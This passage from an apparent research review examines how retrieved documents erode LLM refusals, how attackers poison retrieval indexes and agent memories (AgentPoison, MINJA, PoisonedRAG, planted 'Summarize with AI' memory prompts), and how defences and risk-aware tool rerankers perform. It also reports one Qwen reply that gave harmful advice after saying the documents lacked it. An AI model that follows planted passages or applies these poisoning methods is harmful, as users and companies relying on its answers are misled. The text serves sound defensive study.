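| Phi-4-14B | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

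Every model gave far more accurate answers to harmful questions when the answer was in the documents. Part of that increase came from the documents supplying information the models lacked. Comparing accuracy on harmful and harmless questions helps separate this effect from the effect of refusals. Qwen was about as accurate on harmful questions as on harmless ones (82.9% and 82.4%), so its safety training seems to have prevented very few correct answers. Llama's accuracy was 41.3% on harmful questions and 87.8% on harmless ones, which suggests that its refusals still prevented about half of the correct answers it could have given.

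Qwen gave fewer accurate harmful answers than Gemma without documents, but more when the answer was available. A model's low accuracy without documents therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave with them.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that when the documents held the answer, models that were more accurate on harmless questions tended to be less accurate on harmful ones, with a correlation of −0.70. They had expected the models that use documents best to leak the most. With only five models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

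### Three judges and two kinds of refusal

To measure harm, the researchers used three automated judges: LlamaGuard from Meta, ShieldGemma from Google and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. They counted an answer as harmful if at least two judges flagged it.

By this measure, all five models were most harmful when the answer was in the documents and safest when the documents were random. With on-topic articles, harm stayed near or below the no-document level for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, rose slightly for Phi from a low base, and rose markedly only for Qwen. In one case, Qwen refused a question when it had no documents. Given documents, it wrote that they didn't contain the information, then gave harmful advice anyway, presumably from what it learned in training.

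Qwen's accuracy rose only slightly in the on-topic condition, from 15.9% to 17.3%. The two results are compatible, because an answer can be dangerous without matching the reference answer. Conversely, the judges did not flag some accurate answers that presented dangerous methods as educational, and others that described crimes as history.

The judges often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard and 0.47 or 0.48 for the other two pairs. Much of the disagreement depended on the subject. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, while LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, none of which clearly covers fraud. For fraud, the two-out-of-three rule therefore effectively required both LlamaGuard and WildGuard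 to flag an answer.

The conditions ranked in broadly the same order whichever judge the researchers used. The large effect of including the answer is therefore fairly reliable, but small differences between models and the exact rate of harm are not.

The good results with random documents also need careful interpretation. The models were told to use only the documents, and they often replied that the documents lacked the information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish this from a refusal on safety grounds. A model that doesn't answer a question about explosives because its article is about birds might well answer if given a relevant article.

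### How much of the 2025 claim survives

The random condition counts against the idea that any retrieved text weakens refusals. The length of the retrieved text doesn't explain the harm either, because the most harmful condition used one article, while the on-topic and random conditions usually used three.

A narrower claim fits the newer results better. Documents that contain a harmful answer make all five models more likely to give it. Documents on the same topic that don't contain a harmful answer make some models less safe than they are with no documents, but have little effect on others.

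The no-document condition is an imperfect baseline, though, because its instructions differed from those in the other three conditions. The on-topic and random conditions had the same instructions, and accuracy on harmful questions was higher with on-topic documents than with random ones for every model. Llama, for example, scored 4.3% against 0.3%, and Ministral 18.8% against 0.9%. So the documents' topic may have some effect on all five models, which is partly hidden in the comparison with no documents by the instruction to use only the documents.

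The two studies' results still aren't fully consistent. An and colleagues found a sharp rise for Llama-3-8B with safe documents, but Llama-3.1-8B showed none with on-topic articles in the later benchmark. The studies used different model versions, questions, judges and tests for whether a document was safe. An and colleagues called a document unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, so some of their "safe" sets may have contained part of an answer. The later benchmark excluded any question for which the on-topic articles contained even a partial answer.

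### Pages that warn against the harm

An experiment with real web pages provides more evidence that the topic matters. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests along with a page to fetch. Some pages explained how to do the harmful thing, while others warned against it. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

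The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 across all on-topic pages and 1.72 with off-topic ones. Even pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. In one case, a guide to responding to bomb threats led a model to write a threat that it had refused to write without the guide.

The effect varied between models much as it did in the September benchmark. Warning pages raised the score by 0.93 for Qwen2.5-7B and barely changed it for Gemma-3-12B (−0.05). The score rose by 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B, which could be due to chance. Two research groups using different questions, documents and judges found the same Qwen model especially sensitive to on-topic text.

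The harmful details seem to come mainly from the model's memory. In two Qwen models, about 90% of the three-word sequences in the harmful answers didn't appear in the warning page. The probability that Qwen2.5-7B began its reply with typical words of refusal fell from 0.83 without a page to 0.18 with the warning page. It rose back to 0.65 when GPT-4o replaced the page's dangerous terms with neutral ones. These figures come from 50 requests for which the warning page had already made the answer worse, so they help explain the effect but exaggerate its typical size.

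The average score also depended on timing. It was 2.44 when the model fetched the page before seeing the harmful request and 2.66 when both came together. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse once it has begun to act on a request. Their prompts told the model to answer "based on the content", which probably also made refusal less likely.

An agent can also become less safe when it retrieves records of its own past work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which a harmless record changed a safe response into an unsafe one. The records describe how to carry out actions, and an action that was fine in one setting, such as lighting something, can be dangerous in another.

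### Commercial and newer models

Commercial models show the same problem, often in a milder form. In tests by An and colleagues, unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to about 13% for GPT-4o but only from 0.3% to about 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nawal and colleagues tested warning pages on six commercial or large models. Excluding copyright requests, the average score rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's score without a warning page was 1.00, the lowest possible, so it was refusing essentially every request.

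These models are now old, and none of the experiments described here gave harmful requests and retrieved documents to the leading models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's better resistance to planted instructions suggests that newer models may do well, but resisting an instruction hidden in a page is a different task from refusing a harmful request that the page answers.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the benchmark's questions would break the providers' terms of service and might get the researchers banned. They invite people inside the companies to run the benchmark instead. The benchmark also tests models without the filters and safety instructions that a finished product would probably have.

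### Training models to refuse while searching

Retrieval doesn't always weaken a model's refusals. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-7B 313 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time without retrieval, 27.3% when it could choose whether to search, and 51.0% when the software always added documents. A larger version with 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers 8.8% of the time without search and 7.9% as a search agent, but 17.3% when documents were added automatically.

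Training the smaller model only to answer questions correctly with search raised its harmful rate to 36.3%. Removing unsafe documents from the results lowered the rate only to 35.2%, which fits the evidence that safe documents can also lead to harmful answers. Blocking unsafe searches lowered it only to 31.1%.

Zhan and colleagues then trained the model on ordinary questions and harmful requests together. The training rewarded correct answers to the ordinary questions and safe, helpful replies to the harmful requests. It also gave a smaller reward for each safe search query and a smaller penalty for each unsafe one. The harmful rate fell to 0.2%, and accuracy on ordinary trivia questions stayed at 54.9%.

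The same method worked less well on a model with 3 billion parameters, which still gave harmful answers to 15.0% of the requests and to 48.9% of a harder set of jailbreaks. The researchers didn't test any model larger than 7 billion parameters, and their agents searched only Wikipedia. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a company that rents its assistant models, like the help desk, would have to rely on the model's maker to do the training.

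## What can someone who adds documents to the index change?

In the experiments on refusals, the retrieved documents came from ordinary sources or from the researchers. An attacker can also add documents to a collection so that the retriever returns them for requests they should not answer. Researchers call this corpus poisoning. At the help desk, the attacker could be anyone who can edit a staff wiki, file a ticket that the software later indexes, or publish a web page that the agent reads. The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant model or to anyone's request.

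### Why one passage can come up for many requests

A passage's rank depends on how close its embedding is to the request's, regardless of who wrote it, whether it is true or whether the company approved it, so a stranger's note can outrank an official policy.

In the earlier two-dimensional example with k = 3, the assistant model receives passages A, B and C. Passage C, which contains the rule about identity checks, has the lowest score, 0.80. If somebody adds a passage P with the same vector as the request, (0.8, 0.6), P scores 1.00 and ranks first. C drops to fourth, so the model no longer receives the rule. Any new passage that scores above 0.80 has the same effect, even if everything in it is true.

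One passage can also rank high for a whole group of requests. For n requests with vectors q₁ to qₙ and a passage with vector p:

(1/n) Σ (qᵢ · p) = q̄ · p

Here q̄ is the average of the request vectors. Among passages of length 1, the one pointing in the same direction as q̄ has the highest average score, which equals the length of q̄. For requests at (0.8, 0.6), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.6, 0.8), q̄ has a length of about 0.97, and a passage in its direction scores 1.00, 0.94 and 0.95 with the three requests. If requests point in very different directions, q̄ is short and no single passage can be close to them all. A retriever's exposure therefore depends partly on how widely it spreads requests out, which must be measured by experiment.

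### The 2023 experiments

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) added computer-generated passages to large collections, then searched the collections with questions they had not used to prepare the passages. They counted a search as a success when at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. The table shows the success rates on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions with a collection of 2.6 million passages.

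| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, trained without relevance labels | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, trained further with labels | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on one dataset | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the success rate was at least 50% for every retriever. The passages could also work in collections they were not designed for. Fifty passages prepared with Natural Questions for the first version of Contriever appeared in the results for 94.1% of questions in a collection about finance.

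The attack had limits, however. Passages prepared for one retriever almost never worked on another, so the attacker needed a copy of the retriever in use, though many retrievers are free to download. The attack failed completely against BM25, which doesn't use embeddings. The planted passages also read as gibberish, so a simple filter could catch them.

These retrievers date from 2020 to 2022, and the help desk passes on only five results, so a place in the top 20 wouldn't be enough there. The findings show that the weakness exists, but they are not a good estimate of how severe it is in current products.

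### Passages that are harder to detect

The obvious way to filter out gibberish is to measure perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce planted texts with much lower perplexity without knowing what users will ask. On Natural Questions, these texts had an average perplexity of 231, compared with 8,022 for the older method. On a collection of short questions from the website Quora, a perplexity filter did not reliably distinguish the planted texts from genuine ones.

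The newer texts didn't always rank as well as those made with the older method. On Natural Questions, they reached the top ten in 49% of trials, compared with 77.3% for the older texts. But each took about two minutes to produce, roughly a quarter of the time the older method needed, and on most datasets they worked better than the older texts against retrievers they hadn't been prepared for. Retraining the retriever with such texts as negative examples cut the success rate by only 7.9% in relative terms.

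The planted texts were still meaningless to a human reader, by design. They can push useful passages out of the top k, as P did to passage C, but they don't give the assistant model a false answer to repeat.

### From being retrieved to changing the answer

To change an answer through its content, a planted document has to reach the assistant model and the model has to act on it. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. In symbols:

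Pr(attack works) = Pr(P reaches the model) × Pr(model acts on P | P reaches the model)

Zhong and colleagues mostly measured retrieval, so their success rates are weak evidence about the second factor. The first factor also changes in a full pipeline with chunking and a reranker.

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier attacks that plant documents to make a system give a chosen wrong answer. With only a retriever and a language model, the attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time across six models and three sets of questions. Adding chunking and a reranker cut this to between 12% and 37%. Chunking broke up the text that had made the planted document score well, and the reranker preferred passages that answered the question directly.

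The researchers then designed an attack for the full pipeline, which succeeded 89% to 96% of the time. Four published defences reduced this only to between 65% and 86%. The attacker had the advantage of stand-in models from the same families as those in the pipeline. Still, a reranker seems to protect mainly against attackers who haven't planned for one.

An attacker may not need specially crafted text. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that a document that says Mount Everest is in Spain is about as close to the question "Where is Mount Everest located?" as a document that gives the right answer. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can catch the false document, because training doesn't teach retrievers to judge truth. At the help desk, an attacker could do the same with a wiki page stating that staff who lose a phone no longer need an identity check.

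Whether the assistant model treats such a page as true depends on the model and on what else it receives. GPT-6 Astra strongly resists planted instructions, but that may not protect it here, because the page doesn't instruct the model to do anything. The page looks like a company policy, which the model is supposed to follow.

### When the agent writes to its own index

Many agents keep notes from past sessions and search them when a new session starts. These stored memories work much like a document collection, except that the agent adds the entries. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes the cycle with two equations:

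Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

An attacker can get a false statement into an agent's memory without permission to write to it. After each session, the software updates the memory using a record of that session. At the start of a session, the retriever takes the request and returns memories. If the agent reads a false statement on a web page in session 3, the statement becomes part of that session's record and may enter the memory. The retriever can then return it in any later session with a similar request, long after the page has gone.

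Early research assumed a more powerful attacker. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked three agents: one that drove a simulated car, one that answered questions and one that handled health records. Planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the stored records, but the agents retrieved them in 82% of trials and carried out the attacker's goal in 63%. Ordinary performance fell by less than 1%, so a routine accuracy test would probably have missed the attack.

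The attacker in *AgentPoison* could write directly to the memory, and the attack worked only when the user's request contained a particular phrase. In a later attack called MINJA, the attacker only sent queries to the agent, without direct access to the memory or control of other people's requests. In the reported tests, MINJA planted entries more than 95% of the time, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that those tests largely used idealised conditions.

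Corrupted tool results are a more realistic route, because agents save tool results as part of their normal work. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) noted in July that nobody had tested this route against the most advanced agents. The success rates above therefore show what is possible in a laboratory, not how often a current product would fail.

Memory also blurs the distinction that *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws between permission to store something and authority to influence an action. A help desk has good reason to keep a customer's message on file, but that doesn't mean its agent should treat the message as policy six weeks later. A similarity search returns customer messages and policies in the same way.

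### Attempts on real products

Companies have already tried to plant memories in commercial assistants to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Many were in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, including health and financial services and one security vendor, and some had used free tools made for planting such memories.

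This evidence shows attempts in everyday use but doesn't show that they caused harm. Microsoft demonstrated on a made-up website that an assistant could save such a memory, but its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. It didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the entry or whether any recommendation changed. The effect also varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour that others had reported in its Copilot. Microsoft has an interest in the subject because it sells security products, though the purpose of the prompts it published is fairly clear.

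The companies tried to get one user's assistant to store a sentence that a later search could bring back. They did not add anything to a shared document index. A false page in a company's wiki could affect every employee who asks about its subject.

### Defences that change the search

A defence can intervene when the software stores a text, when the retriever returns it, or just before the agent acts on it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes these three stages for agent memories. Pathmanathan and colleagues developed two defences for the retrieval stage that don't require changes to the assistant model.

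RAGPart splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings in different combinations. It searches with every combination and keeps the documents that come up most often, so a few manipulated words have less influence. The table shows one configuration on Natural Questions, against the strongest of the four attacks the researchers tried. Ordinary success means the search found at least one relevant document, and attack success means it returned at least one planted document.

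| Retriever | Ordinary success before | Ordinary success after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 91% | 6% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 79% | 3% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 81% | 7% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 70% | 5% |

ANCE lost two-thirds of its successful searches, so these figures don't support the paper's claim that the loss of ordinary performance is minimal. A help desk search that failed this often would miss passage C even without an attacker.

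RAGMask hides short stretches of each candidate document in turn and removes any stretch whose absence lowers the document's similarity to the request by more than an adjustable threshold. On a finance collection, ordinary search succeeded for 74% of questions without the defense, and the attack succeeded for 95%. A strict threshold cut the attack's success rate to 7% and ordinary search's to 66%. A looser threshold kept ordinary search at 73% but left the attack at 28%.

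In these tests, the attackers altered documents unrelated to the question so that the retriever would return them. Neither defence is meant to stop a plainly written false page on the right topic. Pathmanathan and colleagues also argue that an attacker who knew about RAGPart would find it hard to evade, but they support this mostly by reasoning.

### Defences that check the answer

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that looks for planted text by its effect on the language model. TRACE measures which words in the retrieved documents most influence the start of the model's answer, and raises an alert if the same influential words recur across documents. With balanced settings, it detected about 88% of attacks, and in about 81% of cases it also identified the attacker's intended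 answer. The check took roughly one second per question on two of the models tested and nine seconds on another.

TRACE's false alarm rate was about 13%. If one question in 1,000 involved planted documents, it would raise about 150 false alarms for every attack it caught. The rate rose to 39% on a small set of 17 questions for which at least three honest documents supported the correct answer. This is a serious weakness because a good document collection should contain honest sources that agree.

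TRACE was tested only against PoisonedRAG, an attack that adds five documents for each targeted question, and only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the balanced setting, an influential phrase must appear in at least four of the five retrieved documents, so a single false page would probably escape detection. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which the help desk doesn't have.

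Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, instead assume that planted documents are rare. The language model answers the question once for each document, using only that document. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents.

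In one test, GPT-4o-mini answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset using ten documents. Without a defence, planting an instruction in the top-ranked document reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 31.2%. With the ReliabilityRAG defence, accuracy was 59.6% under attack and 66.0% without an attack, only slightly lower than with no defence. However, ReliabilityRAG has to run the language model once for each of the ten documents and again for the final answer.

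Shen and colleagues also proved a limit on the attacker's influence. If at most a fifth of the retrieved documents are corrupt and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance that a corrupt document survives shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. To be accurate enough with m honest documents, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 1/(2m) of the time, which is 6.25% for eight honest documents and stricter for more. The checker they used gets about 9% of a standard test wrong. That figure includes other kinds of error, so the condition may still hold, but the experiments are better evidence than the proof for lists of ordinary length.

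The proof does not cover PoisonedRAG, because its five documents can fill all five places. The tie-breaking rule is also less safe at the help desk than on the web. Shen and colleagues treat a high rank as a sign of reliability because web search engines have been developed over decades to resist spam, but a rank based on embeddings reflects only similarity. Suppose the false wiki page contradicts passage C, and neither contradicts A or B. The set of A, B and C then ties with the set of A, B and the false page as the largest consistent set. If the false page ranks above C, the defence removes C, which contains the real rule.

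### Controlling who can write

A simpler defence is to lower the ranking score of text from untrusted sources. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested this on agent memories after adding false statements that contained no instructions and that content screening could not detect. No size of score reduction worked well.

For example, suppose an outside memory that exactly answers the request scores 0.80, and a trusted but only loosely related memory scores 0.70. A penalty below 0.10 leaves the outside memory on top even if it is false, while a penalty above 0.10 puts it below the trusted one even if it is true and useful. The paper suggests reserving a limited number of places for each kind of source instead, but it didn't build or test that design.

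The other option is to keep untrusted text out of the index. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, that ran the same language model. Attacks succeeded much less often against OpenClaw, which the paper attributes to its stricter policy on what to store. Because the agents shared a model, testing the model alone could not have revealed this difference. The result comes from only one model and two agents. An agent that stores less will also retain less of the information it needs.

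For the help desk, this would mean letting only a few people edit the policy collection and keeping tickets and web pages in a separate index. That would stop the stranger who files a misleading ticket, but not an employee with editing rights or someone who has stolen that employee's password. It also wouldn't help an agent that searches the open web, where the company doesn't control who publishes.

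Deleting a planted page from the index may not undo all its effects. The retriever can no longer return the page, but any memories the agent wrote after reading it remain, as do any summaries or procedures based on those memories. A survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues, which drew on 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair these derived records or on whether the false information returns once the agent starts learning again.

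## Should rerankers and tool retrievers weigh risk as well as relevance?

Even if a company controls who can write to its index, a search still finds more candidates than the assistant model can use. The reranker picks the few documents the model will read or the few tools it will be able to use. If the search returns a tool for deleting accounts, the model could then delete accounts by mistake or because of a planted instruction.

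Rerankers and tool retrievers learn to rank by relevance, and the usual tests also measure relevance, so a list full of dangerous tools can score well.

### What NDCG leaves out

A standard measure of ranking quality is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each item has a gain g, which in the simplest version is 1 if the task needs the item and 0 if it doesn't. Gains count for less further down the list:

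DCG@5 = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for ranks i = 1 to 5

NDCG@5 = DCG@5 / (DCG@5 of the best possible list)

In an invented example, the request about the lost phone needs two tools, one to check the employee's identity and one to switch off two-step login. The table shows two possible search results, with each tool's risk rated from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical).

| Rank | List A | Risk | List B | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
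| 1 | Switch off two-step login for one account (needed) | 4 | Switch off two-step login for one account (needed) | 4 |
| 2 | Show an account's login settings | 2 | Switch off two-step login for a department | 4 |
| 3 | Check an employee's identity (needed) | 2 | Check an employee's identity (needed) | 2 |
| 4 | Search the help articles | 1 | Delete an account | 4 |
| 5 | Open a repair ticket | 2 | Export staff login records | 3 |

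In both lists, the needed tools are at ranks 1 and 3, so DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best possible list has them at ranks 1 and 2, for a DCG of 1.63. So both lists have an NDCG of 0.92, although list A contains one tool at risk level 3 or above and list B contains four. The scores match because a tool the task doesn't need has a gain of zero, whether it searches help articles or deletes accounts.

NDCG has the same limitation for documents. If a stranger's note and the official policy are both on topic, both count as relevant, and the score doesn't show which ranked higher.

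One remedy is to multiply each document's similarity score by a weight for its type of source, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). With a weight of 0.5 for unofficial notes and 1 for policies, a note scoring 0.90 drops to 0.45, below a policy scoring 0.80. On a collection of 120 health documents, the average number of relevant documents in the top five rose from 2.4 to 3.6.

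That test was small and assumed that the software could identify unreliable sources from their metadata. A false page in a trusted wiki would keep its full weight, and a true, useful note from a source rated unreliable would lose as much weight as a false one. Score penalties for agent memories had the second problem too.

Rerankers may also have biases that nobody intended. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites evidence that neural search models favour text written by language models. If so, a machine-written summary could outrank the policy it summarises, and NDCG wouldn't reveal the bias.

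### A reranker with a separate risk score

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) presented the most detailed proposal for tools, *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, at the CIKM conference in November. They assigned risk levels to 6,108 tools from two benchmarks, UltraTool and Seal-Tools.

| Level | Meaning | UltraTool | Seal-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, safe | Reads only, with no side effects or sensitive access | 47.1% | 68.9% |
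| 2, low | Minor reversible actions or non-sensitive personal data | 39.3% | 29.4% |
| 3, medium | Sensitive data or lasting changes | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 4, high | Irreversible actions, security controls or system-level permissions | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| 5, critical | Large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe privacy loss | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Their reranker adds two small neural networks, called heads, to an existing embedding model. The relevance head reads the request and the tool's description. The risk head reads only the description. Both give a score between 0 and 1, and the reranker combines them:

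s(q, t) = f_rel(q, t) − λ · f_risk(t)

The risk head learns to give a tool at level r a score of (r − 1)/4, so level 2 scores 0.25 and level 4 scores 0.75. The operator chooses λ, the weight on risk, and can change it without retraining.

Suppose the help desk's library also has a tool that issues a one-time login code, which would let the employee in without weakening the account's security. The relevance head scores this tool at 0.82 and the tool that switches off two-step login at 0.86. Their risk scores are 0.25 and 0.75, respectively.

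| λ | Switch off two-step login | Issue a one-time code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.860 | 0.820 |
| 0.05 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| 0.08 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.10 | 0.785 | 0.795 |
| 0.20 | 0.710 | 0.770 |

The two tools swap ranks at λ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.08. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in their main tests. The risk penalty then lowers a tool's score by at most 0.1, so a safer tool can overtake a riskier one only if their relevance scores differ by less than 0.1.

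A further step blends each tool's score with the scores of related tools, mainly to improve relevance. An optional filter then works down the ranking and picks the final five tools, skipping near-duplicates. It allows at most one tool at level 3 or above and at most two tools that each have several sensitive permissions, such as running code or handling passwords.

The rule filter would keep the first tool in list B and skip the other three risky ones. But it selects by rank, without checking which risky tool the task needs. If the tool for deleting an account had ranked first, the filter would have kept it and skipped the one for switching off two-step login.

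### How much the risk score helps

Li and colleagues defined new measures of exposure. RVR@5 is the average share of the top five tools at level 3 or above, and SRR@5 is the share at level 4 or above. RVR@5 separates the two lists, with a score of 0.2 for list A and 0.8 for list B.

A third measure, sNDCG, is NDCG with no credit for tools at level 4 or 5. It still gives lists A and B equal scores, because unneeded tools already earn no credit under NDCG, so the change can only remove credit from tools that the task needs.

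The researchers compared their system with eight general-purpose rerankers. The table shows results for UltraTool's 1,000 test requests, including the baselines with the best relevance and the lowest exposure.

| System | NDCG@5 | RVR@5 | SRR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2-1.5B reranker (most relevant baseline) | 0.505 | 0.178 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2-0.5B reranker (lowest-exposure baseline) | 0.275 | 0.119 | 0.042 |
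| New relevance head only | 0.558 | 0.188 | 0.097 |
| Both heads, with blended scores | 0.562 | 0.145 | 0.062 |
| Both heads, blended scores and rule filter | 0.522 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| Retriever alone with rule filter | 0.410 | 0.066 | 0.023 |

Improving relevance alone made exposure slightly worse, raising RVR from 0.176 to 0.188. This is plausible because a tool that deletes files matches many requests about files.

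With the risk head and blended scores, the average list contained about 0.7 risky tools instead of 0.9. The gain is modest, and the standard deviation of the RVR across three training runs was 0.028, nearly as large as the improvement over the original retriever. One ordinary reranker exposed fewer risky tools but was much worse at finding relevant ones.

The rule filter accounted for most of the reduction in RVR. Adding it alone to the original retriever gave a slightly lower RVR than the full system. Part of this reduction comes from the test's design, because the filter and RVR use the same labels. For example, if the filter allows at most one risky tool in five, RVR can't exceed 0.2.

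The gain in relevance looks better supported. The new system searched the whole library while the baselines could rerank only 100 candidates, but its NDCG was even higher, at 0.621, when it was limited to the same 100. However, it was trained on questions from the benchmark, and the general-purpose rerankers probably weren't. On Seal-Tools, where few tools are risky, RVR fell from 0.020 to 0.011, or to 0.007 with the rule filter.

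### The cost of hiding useful tools

For requests that need a risky tool, Li and colleagues measured how often at least one of the needed risky tools reached the top five. This happened for 66.0% of the requests with the relevance head alone, 50.6% with the risk head added, and 39.7% with the full system, which includes the rule filter.

For requests that needed only low-risk tools, risky tools made up just 2.6% of the results even with the relevance head alone, and 1.0% with the full system. Most risky tools therefore appeared in response to requests that needed at least one, where hiding them is most likely to block legitimate work.

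The filter is easier to justify when a safe tool closely resembles dangerous ones. In a test on 30 such requests, the full system cut RVR from 0.393 to 0.111. NDCG also fell, from 0.658 to 0.478, so the safer lists were still less useful.

These experiments measured how many risky tools an agent would see. No agent used the tools, so the experiments didn't measure how much harm one would do with them. Hiding a tool could even increase the harm if the agent instead used a more powerful one that the search had left visible.

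### How reliable are the risk labels?

Three AI systems (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) first labeled each tool from its name and description. The researchers kept unanimous labels, took the middle label when the systems differed by one level, and reviewed wider disagreements themselves. The systems all gave the same label to 84.4% of the tools in Seal-Tools but only 45.7% of those in UltraTool, whose descriptions are vaguer.

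A human expert then labelled 150 randomly chosen tools without seeing the released labels. The expert's labels matched the released ones exactly for 60.0% of the tools and were within one level for 77.3%. But about 62% of all the tools had a released label of 1 (safe), so labelling every tool 1 would have produced exact matches about as often.

Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.362. The labels therefore contain some information, but not enough to decide which tools an agent may use. Most of the large disagreements were about access to personal, financial or health data, which the human rated as riskier. So a tool that reads health records could pass the rule filter with a label of 2 when a careful reviewer would give it a 4.

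Better labels seem possible. In a separate project with a written scoring guide, a human and an AI system classified 150 tools by whether they could read, write or administer, and agreed on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. That task was easier, with three categories instead of five. Here too, the human usually chose the higher category when the two disagreed.

Even with perfect labels, the risk head would be limited because its input includes neither the request nor the arguments of a call, such as which account to change. The tool that switches off two-step login gets the same risk score whether the request comes from an employee who lost a phone or from a stranger. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such cases to checks made just before a tool runs.

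### When the description is misleading

The relevance and risk heads both depend on the tool's description, which its supplier often writes. A supplier who wants the tool used more, or an attacker, can reword the description so that the tool displaces a safer one from the results, much as a planted document can displace a policy.

Tool descriptions easily influence which tools language models choose, and nothing ensures that a description matches what the tool does. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often. *BiasBusters* (2025), the first benchmark for bias in tool selection, found that models can be biased even without deliberate manipulation, but it used synthetic requests and covered few models.

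Those studies tested the language model's choice among tools it could already see. Retrievers are probably vulnerable too, because they match requests against the same tool descriptions. Anthropic advises developers to include words that users are likely to use so that its tool search can find the right tool. The advice is sensible, but a dishonest supplier can also follow it to get its own tools retrieved.

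Many tool descriptions are poor even when their suppliers don't intend to deceive. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 856 tools that found at least one quality problem in 97.1% of the descriptions. If a description fails to mention that a tool deletes data, the risk head has no direct evidence of that danger. Li and colleagues didn't test deceptive descriptions. A safer process would base the labels on the tool's actual permissions and prevent its supplier from changing those labels.

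### Hiding tools or checking calls

The alternative to hiding risky tools is to return everything relevant and check each call before it runs. For a particular harmful call, the chance that it goes through is:

Pr(call runs) = Pr(tool is visible) × Pr(model makes the call | visible) × Pr(check misses it | call made)

Suppose the tool is visible 60% of the time, the model makes the harmful call in 20% of those cases, and the check misses 11% of such calls. The overall chance that a harmful call gets through is 1.3%. Without the check, it would be 12%, and showing the tool half as often would reduce that only to 6%. With both safeguards, it would be about 0.7%.

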